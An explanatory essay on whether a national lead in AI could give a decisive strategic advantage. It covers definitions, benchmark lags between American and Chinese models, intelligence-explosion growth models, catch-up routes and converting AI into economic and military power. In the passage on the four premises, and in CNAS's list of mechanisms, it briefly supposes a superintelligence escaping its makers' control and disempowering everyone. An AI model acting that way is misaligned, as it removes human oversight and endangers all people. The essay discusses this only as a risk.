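# Can a national lead in AI give a decisive strategic advantage, and how does the belief that it can drive conflict between states?

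## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a position in which one actor can secure its preferred outcomes against all others and sustain that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Writers on national security have since used it for what a state, usually the United States, might gain by building very advanced AI before its rivals, usually China. Some conclude that the United States has to build it first. Others doubt that any lead in AI could give a state such an advantage, and worry more about what a frightened rival would do to prevent it.

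Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms are imprecise. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, report that experts use "superintelligence" both for systems that outperform the brightest people in every domain and for systems that outperform all of humanity combined. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, instead use "powerful AI" to mean systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

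An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing. As long as research depends on human experts, their number and working speed limit its pace. Once AI systems can do most or all of the work, that limit no longer applies, and better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. Computing power and energy would still limit progress, though Amadori and colleagues describe a further conjecture that AI would loosen those constraints too, for instance by designing faster chips.

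A lead is the number of months by which one state's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the rival's at the same moment. The same lead can go with a small gap or an enormous one, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year and one state is six months ahead. Its systems then score about 1.4 times as high as its rival's. If the measure doubles every month, they score 64 times as high. This is why people who think a short lead could be decisive put so much weight on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

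### Bostrom's definition and a stricter one

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. Domination requires much more than the ability to destroy a rival, since two nuclear powers can each destroy the other without either being dominant. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that the notion is relative to its time, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

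Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how long the advantage has to last. Patell and Guest use a newer definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, in which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and hold that position indefinitely. Under this broad definition, a state that could win any battle but could not get its way in trade or diplomacy would fall short. The advantage would also have to be permanent, or as near to permanent as politics allows. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks technical conditions make it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would give a state such an advantage.

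*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses an even more demanding definition, under which the holder must have effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. Read literally, this means a state has no decisive strategic advantage if an opponent has even one missile submarine that the state cannot find. That seems too strict as a general definition, because a state can impose its will on others who are still able to hurt it, as long as the harm would not be bad enough to stop it.

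### What the term does not mean

A lead is a head start, and a decisive strategic advantage is a position of power that a head start might or might not produce. A first-mover advantage lies somewhere between them. It is what a state gains by having a technology before others, such as early profits, early experience and perhaps the chance to set standards. These gains usually shrink as rivals invest and imitate. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts this with a case in which the gap widens over time and the follower becomes less and less able to challenge the leader. Even that would be economic dominance rather than a decisive strategic advantage, because a poor country with a secure nuclear arsenal can still refuse a rich one's demands.

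Ordinary military superiority is not a decisive strategic advantage either. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger side but did not get the political outcome it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off attempts at contact. He concludes that an actor can be "merely much more powerful" than another and still be unable to impose its will by morally acceptable means.

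The cases show how hard it is to remake a society that resists, so they are good evidence against the claim when the definition covers all levers of power. They are weak evidence against the claim that a state could disarm a rival or forbid it to build certain machines. There is also little to gain on North Sentinel, as Mateusz concedes.

Hegemony is the loosest of these ideas. A hegemon writes many of the rules, and most states go along, partly because they benefit and partly because defiance would hurt them, but they can still defy it. The United States was a hegemon in 1991. The Soviet Union had collapsed and no other state came close to American power, but Moscow still had enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, so the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies could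 use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". That would be a lasting hegemony. Whether it would also be a decisive strategic advantage depends on whether the other side could still use its missiles.

### Dominance below and above the nuclear threshold

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses that question about the missiles to distinguish two kinds of advantage a state might get from AI-designed "superweapons". The first, which it calls subnuclear dominance, would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The second, a strategic monopoly, would upend the nuclear balance itself and let one state decide the fate of its rivals. Examples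 include technologies that would reveal the position of submarines or mobile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

Only strategic monopoly comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, though the boundary is less clear than the two labels suggest. A government whose power grid and banks had collapsed under a cyberattack might well consider a nuclear reply, so weapons that leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact could be too dangerous to use in full. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison shows how large a gap they have in mind, but the Spaniards had help from smallpox and many local allies, and the Aztecs could not retaliate against Spain.

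In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) prefer the term "decisive military advantage", meaning decisive superiority over states that lack superintelligence. This concept is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only military power. They say superintelligence would give a state this advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

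Speed matters because military advantage is relative. If superintelligence improved a military gradually, other states would have time to run their own projects and keep rough parity. They would also have time to interfere if they could see early on where the leader was heading. A gradual improvement could still add up to a decisive advantage if one state went ahead unimpeded, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumption of a decisive military advantage made by people who favour a race, and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous. They do not claim that either condition will hold.

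### Two test cases

A state might have AI-equipped forces that would win every conventional war, against any coalition, while a rival's nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities. Such a state has subnuclear dominance, but not a strategic monopoly or a decisive military advantage in Katzke and Futerman's sense. It also lacks a decisive strategic advantage, because the rival can still refuse its demands on the matters the rival cares about most. The rival is protected by its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. When both sides have this capability, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each from a large-scale nuclear attack. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes it as a limit on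 great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

Patell and Guest require only that expected harm to the leader fall below an unacceptably disastrous level, so in principle the leader need not eliminate the threat from every warhead. In practice, this requirement is little easier to meet. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts say that even if a first strike were 95 per cent effective, the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. With an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would survive.

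Suppose a state dominates all others, including nuclear powers, for two years before a rival catches up. By Coates's definition it never had a decisive strategic advantage, because its dominance did not last, but by Bostrom's it may have had one and let it lapse, depending on what it could have done in those two years. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that a dominant state could make its position permanent by forcibly stopping all other AI programmes, through threats or war, and two years might be plenty of time to do so.

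How long the advantage lasts depends partly on the character of whoever holds it. The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949 and was a much weaker position than a decisive strategic advantage would be. The United States did not use it to conquer the world, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute to ethical, political and normative constraints. A state under similar constraints could hold overwhelming power for a while and then lose it.

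### The argument in four premises

Amadori and colleagues give the name "dominance doctrine" to the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority over all others. They survey this view rather than defend it, and their main exhibit is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out a similar chain, from a small initial lead through automated AI research to economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

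1. A lead of months becomes a large capability gap.
2. The leading state turns that gap into national power before its rivals catch up.
3. That power defeats nuclear retaliation.
4. The advantage lasts.

All four premises have to be true. A state could build superintelligence early and then spend years getting it into factories and armed forces, or could do that quickly and still face submarines it cannot find. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance of being true. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 6 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative. The premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to judge each in isolation and multiply the results. An AI system capable enough to redesign an economy within months is also more likely to find a way around missile defences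 or submarine stealth, so someone who expects a very steep intelligence explosion can reasonably think it likely that all four premises are true.

The four premises concern what a real state could do in the foreseeable future. Mateusz separates this practical thesis from a theoretical one, that some possible AI technology would give a modern superpower a decisive strategic advantage. One can consistently accept the theoretical thesis and reject the practical one. The premises also rest on the assumption that the leading state controls what it builds. If a superintelligence escaped control and disempowered its makers and everyone else, no state would have gained anything. Such an AI could wreck civilisation without being able to reliably reorder world politics in one country's favour, so doubts about the four premises are no particular reason to worry less about losing control of AI.

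### Acting on the argument when it is false

A separate claim is that rivals may believe premises 1 to 4 and act on them even if one is false. This is because an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage has to come before the advantage exists, so the attacker must rely on a forecast, such as whether its submarines will remain safe. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but the usual term in the study of war is preventive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an assault believed to be imminent.

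The attacker also does not have to be sure. Its leaders fear an existential threat to the state, meaning a threat to its sovereignty or regime rather than to humanity's survival. With so much at stake, even a modest probability may make a dangerous act look prudent, and Patell and Guest think that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid such a threat. Assurances from the leading state may not help much, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

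Uncertainty can also make a preventive war less attractive to a rival. Patell and Guest point out that the rival's leaders may doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten their country's survival. They may also expect any such advantage to be temporary. Patell and Guest propose that the leading state show restraint to increase doubts that it would threaten its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Even without a preventive attack, a mistaken belief that a decisive advantage is within reach could do lasting harm. Mateusz describes a race in which neither side can gain a decisive advantage, and the United States and China end up in a stand-off much like the Cold War, with AI-enhanced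 weapons on each side and proxy wars that could escalate.

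## Whether a lead of months can become a large gap in capability

Most published estimates put the United States several months ahead of China in AI. The first premise is that a lead this short can become a large capability gap. That depends on how fast AI improves during those months and on how easily the follower can copy the leader.

### The size of the American lead

The research institute Epoch AI has the most systematic figures. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison includes models released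 up to December 2025.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average. An earlier Epoch AI figure was three months. The strongest open models are Chinese, so this lag is a guide to China's position, but a rough one, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish some open models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its better ones closed. The averages of seven months and four months cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that China is catching up.

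The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has given a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These tasks cover a narrower range of skills than Epoch AI's index but are of more direct military interest. Chris McGuire's essay in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection from the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives an American lead of seven months. McGuire credits export controls on chips with helping to create the lead but doesn't explain how anyone measured it. His number is the same as Epoch AI's average and may well come from it, so it is weak confirmation.

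In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and scaling01, a pseudonymous commentator, was writing a day after the release. But Kimi K3 also came third on an independent index, behind the same two American models. These results suggest that the American lead on public tests is months at most.

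The lag also depends on how one measures it. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost 8 points higher. That is more than six months of progress, since the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159, a range equivalent to about nine months of progress, though some of that error probably affects all the scores in the same direction. These estimates also cover only models that the public or outside testers have seen, so they would miss a much better model that an American company kept for its own use.

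### What a fixed lead is worth under steady growth

If capability doubles every d months and the follower reaches each level of capability L months after the leader, the leader's systems are always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's.

One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. McGuire reports that the best time horizon in software rose from two minutes to nearly five hours in two years. That is about seven doublings, or one every three to four months. If the doubling time is four months, a leader seven months ahead has a time horizon about 3.4 times the follower's. A four-month lead makes it 2 times as long, and a 14-month lead, the top of Epoch AI's range, makes it about 11 times as long. If the doubling time is seven months, as the evaluation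 group METR estimated in 2025, a seven-month lead makes it 2 times as long.

Under steady growth these ratios never change. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that any gap "could only grow over time" under the exponential progress of an intelligence explosion. This is true of the absolute difference between the two sides, but the ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks.

Such a ratio is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the scale used. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. On Epoch AI's index, similarly, a model with 158 points scores about 5 per cent higher than one with 150. Cunningham, Althoff and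 colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the better model about 3,000 times as capable. A lag in months avoids this problem, since the date at which a follower matches a leader's old score is the same on either scale.

None of these scales measures power. A state whose models can handle tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival's can does not necessarily have 3.4 times the military strength. It may be no stronger than before if its armed forces are slow to adopt the models, or far stronger if one of the newly possible tasks is breaking into its rival's military networks.

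### Why the speed of takeoff matters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether a small lead becomes a large gap depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

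To judge how far ahead a leading AI project might be, Bostrom tabulated the lags in past technology races and found that the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik, and the first American in space followed Yuri Gagarin by less than a month. By this standard an American lead of four to seven months in AI is short but not unusual. It would let the leading project complete takeoff before a rival began only if takeoff took less than about half a year. These cases are an imperfect guide, because AI may help to build its successors, as satellites did not.

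Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of "mere months" assumes a fast takeoff, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is early to judge that prediction, but Kimi K3's results in July 2026 count against it.

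Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in a 2019 essay that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff that lasted for years and included several projects at once. He reasoned that the same lead in time produces a larger technological gap when technology advances faster. A few years' lead mattered less in a century when weapons changed slowly than it would in a period when decades of change took place in a few years.

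A simple case in Ord's paper shows how strong this point is. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. If capability had been doubling every four months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise from 2.8 to about 33,000. The second number calls for caution, for the reasons about scales given above, but five years is a long time in AI on any scale, given that GPT-4 only came out in March 2023.

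### Growth that feeds on itself

The most dramatic models have no fixed pace of improvement. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability, so a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. Capability then grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date at which the formula goes to infinity. A follower L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago, which is proportional to 1/(T − t + L). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore 1 + L/(T − t).

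Ord lists the growth curves that follow from other assumptions about how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's for a six-month lead under some of these curves, with steady growth for comparison.

| Rate of improvement | A year before T | A month before T | A week before T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every four months (no T) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
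| Proportional to capability to the power 1.5 | 2.3 | 49 | about 730 |
| Proportional to capability squared | 1.5 | 7 | 27 |
| Proportional to capability cubed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

A year before T, the self-accelerating curves all give a smaller gap than steady doubling does, so a small gap today is no evidence against a huge one later. The table also shows that a week before T the ratio could be 5 or 730, depending on the strength of the feedback, which nobody knows.

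These formulas cannot hold all the way to T, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. He also argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than earlier models imply. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do the same, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each cycle adds. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. For example, if the first cycle took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can shorten the cycle indefinitely, since training runs and chip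 production take time.

This offers little comfort to someone worried about premise 1, because a large gap requires growth to accelerate but not to reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reach infinity. With a six-month lead, the leader's measure would be about 6 times the follower's after six months and about 220 times after a year.

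Ord guesses that progress in an intelligence explosion would begin at a steady human pace, accelerate as AI took over more of the research, settle into a much faster steady pace once generation times stopped falling, and finally level off. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a six-month lead would put the leader 2.8 times ahead at the start and 64 times ahead in the fast phase. The gap would close once the follower also levelled off, six months after the leader. If progress levelled off early, the leader might never be 64 times ahead. Ord thinks that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about states, but both claims depend on the acceleration happening.

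### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

AI already helps with AI research. For growth to accelerate itself, this help has to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help would be enough. Their calculation concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. They multiply together three responses:

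- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort,
- how much research effort, in effect, rises with AI capability,
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

Each is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 per cent change in another. If their product exceeds 1, better AI speeds up research enough to raise the growth rate, even without more researchers or chips.

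Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the response of efficiency to research effort at 1. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch AI's index vary with computing power. For the three responses to multiply to at least 1, the response of research productivity to capability must be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

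Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. It comes mainly from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence for any benefit was inconclusive, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true number below 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

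But the conclusion that research is not yet accelerating itself is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate exceeds. Other changes would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of input is producing less progress than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues add that the benefit per index point has probably been increasing, so an estimate below the threshold today could soon be above it.

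Other evidence about AI's contribution is mixed. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Recent system cards report that models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the code for new Claude models, and McGuire takes this as a sign that progress has become self-reinforcing. But a company could automate all of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to run.

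If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, one might expect overall progress to accelerate. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, but links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Since September 2024 the top score has risen in a straight line, even though AI has become much more useful to researchers. Perhaps AI helps less than researchers believe, or perhaps its help has only offset the growing difficulty of the problems. A straight line on this index doesn't rule out later acceleration. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion.

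In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a seven-month lead would make the leader's time horizon 38 times as long as the follower's, instead of 3.4 times. That would be a large gap on a benchmark, even without runaway growth.

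An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than other work. Progress in one part of a process may also stop helping once another part becomes the bottleneck. If training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI removes almost all the computing power needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. A state might therefore be years ahead of its rival in writing software but only a few months ahead in engineering or planning military operations.

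### How followers catch up

All the ratios above assume that the follower stays the same number of months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers. They argue that a race needs a finish line, and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one in AI. Without such an advantage, the leading state cannot dominate the others, at least if they act together, and they may eventually catch up.

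Whether a lead lasts also affects whether racing makes sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view of those who favour a race. A state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, although both sides would be better off if neither raced than if both did. But the 4 and the 0 depend on the winner keeping its lead. If the loser can catch up, racing alone is worth less and falling behind does less harm. Racing also has drawbacks, including less time for safety work. Once these are included, a state may do better by holding back as long as its rival does too. Jessica Brandt, another contributor to the collection by McGuire and colleagues, rejects the metaphor of a race and compares the competition to a decathlon.

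A follower can catch up in several ways. It can start from open models, which by Epoch AI's figures are about four months behind the best closed ones. It can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. It can steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and for a while have a system as good as the leader's. It can also make the same discoveries independently, which is easier once it knows they are possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored higher than o1-mini, one of OpenAI's September models. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much DeepSeek discovered independently and how much it copied.

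Followers also need less computing power than the leader did to reach the same level. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 19 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with a fifth of the computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a follower seven months behind can reach the leader's old level with about half the computing power, provided it has learned the same methods.

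None of these routes gives the follower more chips, and chips may matter more once AI does the research. A state that steals the leader's best model but has a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and has less capacity for their experiments, so it would start level and then fall behind again. This is one reason export controls are so contentious. McGuire estimates that the American decision to allow sales of powerful chips to China could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. The leader may also face limits on expanding its computing power at home. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

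The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best models secret. This stops distillation and deprives rivals of examples to imitate, but the leader also gives up the revenue that pays for more chips. Secrecy does little against a well-placed spy. During a rapid takeoff, even partly successful copying would greatly reduce the lead. If capability were doubling every month, cutting the follower's lag from six months to two would reduce the leader's advantage from 64 times the follower's capability to 4 times.

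## Turning better AI into national power

Even if the leading state keeps its best models out of its rivals' hands and the capability gap grows large, it still has to turn those models into national power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but argues that having it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AI would have to be able to do specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. CNAS adds that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

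CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which the United States or China might gain or lose power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity,
- influence over the global information environment,
- new military capabilities,
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control,
- downstream political effects.

Each takes time, but delay alone does not cancel a lead. If both countries need three years to put a new model to use, the one that had it seven months earlier still finishes seven months earlier. But if the follower needs only two years, it finishes five months before the leader. Premise 2 therefore depends on both how quickly each side invents AI and how quickly it adopts it.

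### Economic growth that compounds

Before a better model makes a country much richer, firms have to reorganise work around it, and someone has to build the data centres, power plants and factories it needs. According to timings RAND collected for its model of economic dominance, data centres take between 15 months and five and a half years to build, and chip plants between two and a half and six and a half years. Smartphones, which spread quickly, took four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent adoption. All of these times are longer than the current American lead in AI.

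Better AI could quickly become national power if it makes economic growth accelerate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, starts from AI and robots that can do all cognitive and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. The post assumes that output grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as capability does in some models of an intelligence explosion. Under this assumption, an economy that starts 50 per cent larger than its rival is 6 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold, and 51 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold, even though both have the same technology throughout. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

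Countries that trade with one another grow together, so a state could outgrow all the others only if it began with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to manufacturers in countries such as Germany. German plants would then produce robots, which would build more robots there. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable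 sales. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

RAND simulated two economies for 20 years after one had a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income. This happened in about 42 per cent of runs even with a three-month head start, compared with 60 per cent with a 24-month one.

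These figures should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range from which RAND randomly drew the strength of AI self-improvement. In five-eighths of that range, a technological gap widens by itself, and those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. This implies that about 78 per cent of runs with self-improvement this strong reach a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other runs. The economic route to dominance therefore depends heavily on the same acceleration that premise 1 requires. It is also slow by the standards of the AI debate, since the leader takes about ten years on average to get 100 times ahead with self-improvement. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that firms can deploy it reliably.

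The follower could use those years to try to slow the leader. RAND tested a package of measures to restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

### Leading in some things and not in others

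American firms' large share of the world's AI computing power is the best reason to expect the United States to turn an AI lead into wealth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a theoretical study of work under AGI, finds that growth would come to depend on expanding computing power, because computers could do all the work that growth requires. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent.

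Kahl nevertheless doubts that either country will win in every domain of the competition. The domains he identifies include the best models, computing infrastructure, the spread of technologies and standards abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Leading in one does not automatically mean leading in the others. The United States could continue to have the best models while China sells cheaper, slightly less advanced ones around the world and puts more AI into machines. Kahl calls the likely result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treats innovation, adoption by national security organisations and adoption by the economy as separate races.

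JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same division, with the United States betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage and China betting on adoption, scale and physical systems. The Lowy Institute quotes the writer Dan Wang, who is sceptical that AI will give a decisive strategic advantage and thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Wang wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI.

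Kahl's argument fits the AI of January 2026 well. He observes that the best American models were only marginally better than the best Chinese ones at drafting text, writing routine code or answering customers. But his domains may not stay separate if one country has superintelligence. A system that could design robots, run factories and plan power grids might turn a lead in models into a lead in manufacturing, though construction would still take time. Much of the disagreement between Kahl and those who expect a decisive advantage is about how capable AI will become.

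### New military capabilities

A better AI model can strengthen a military by helping it invent new weapons, use existing ones better or attack computer networks. New weapons could bring the largest gains but require the most steps. Researchers have to make a discovery, engineers have to turn it into a design, and the armed forces have to test the weapon, buy it in quantity and train people to use it.

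AI could make the research much faster. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The United States and its rivals have no experience of planning for change at that speed. Outside observers might also see little of the progress, because a state could make some discoveries inside a data centre.

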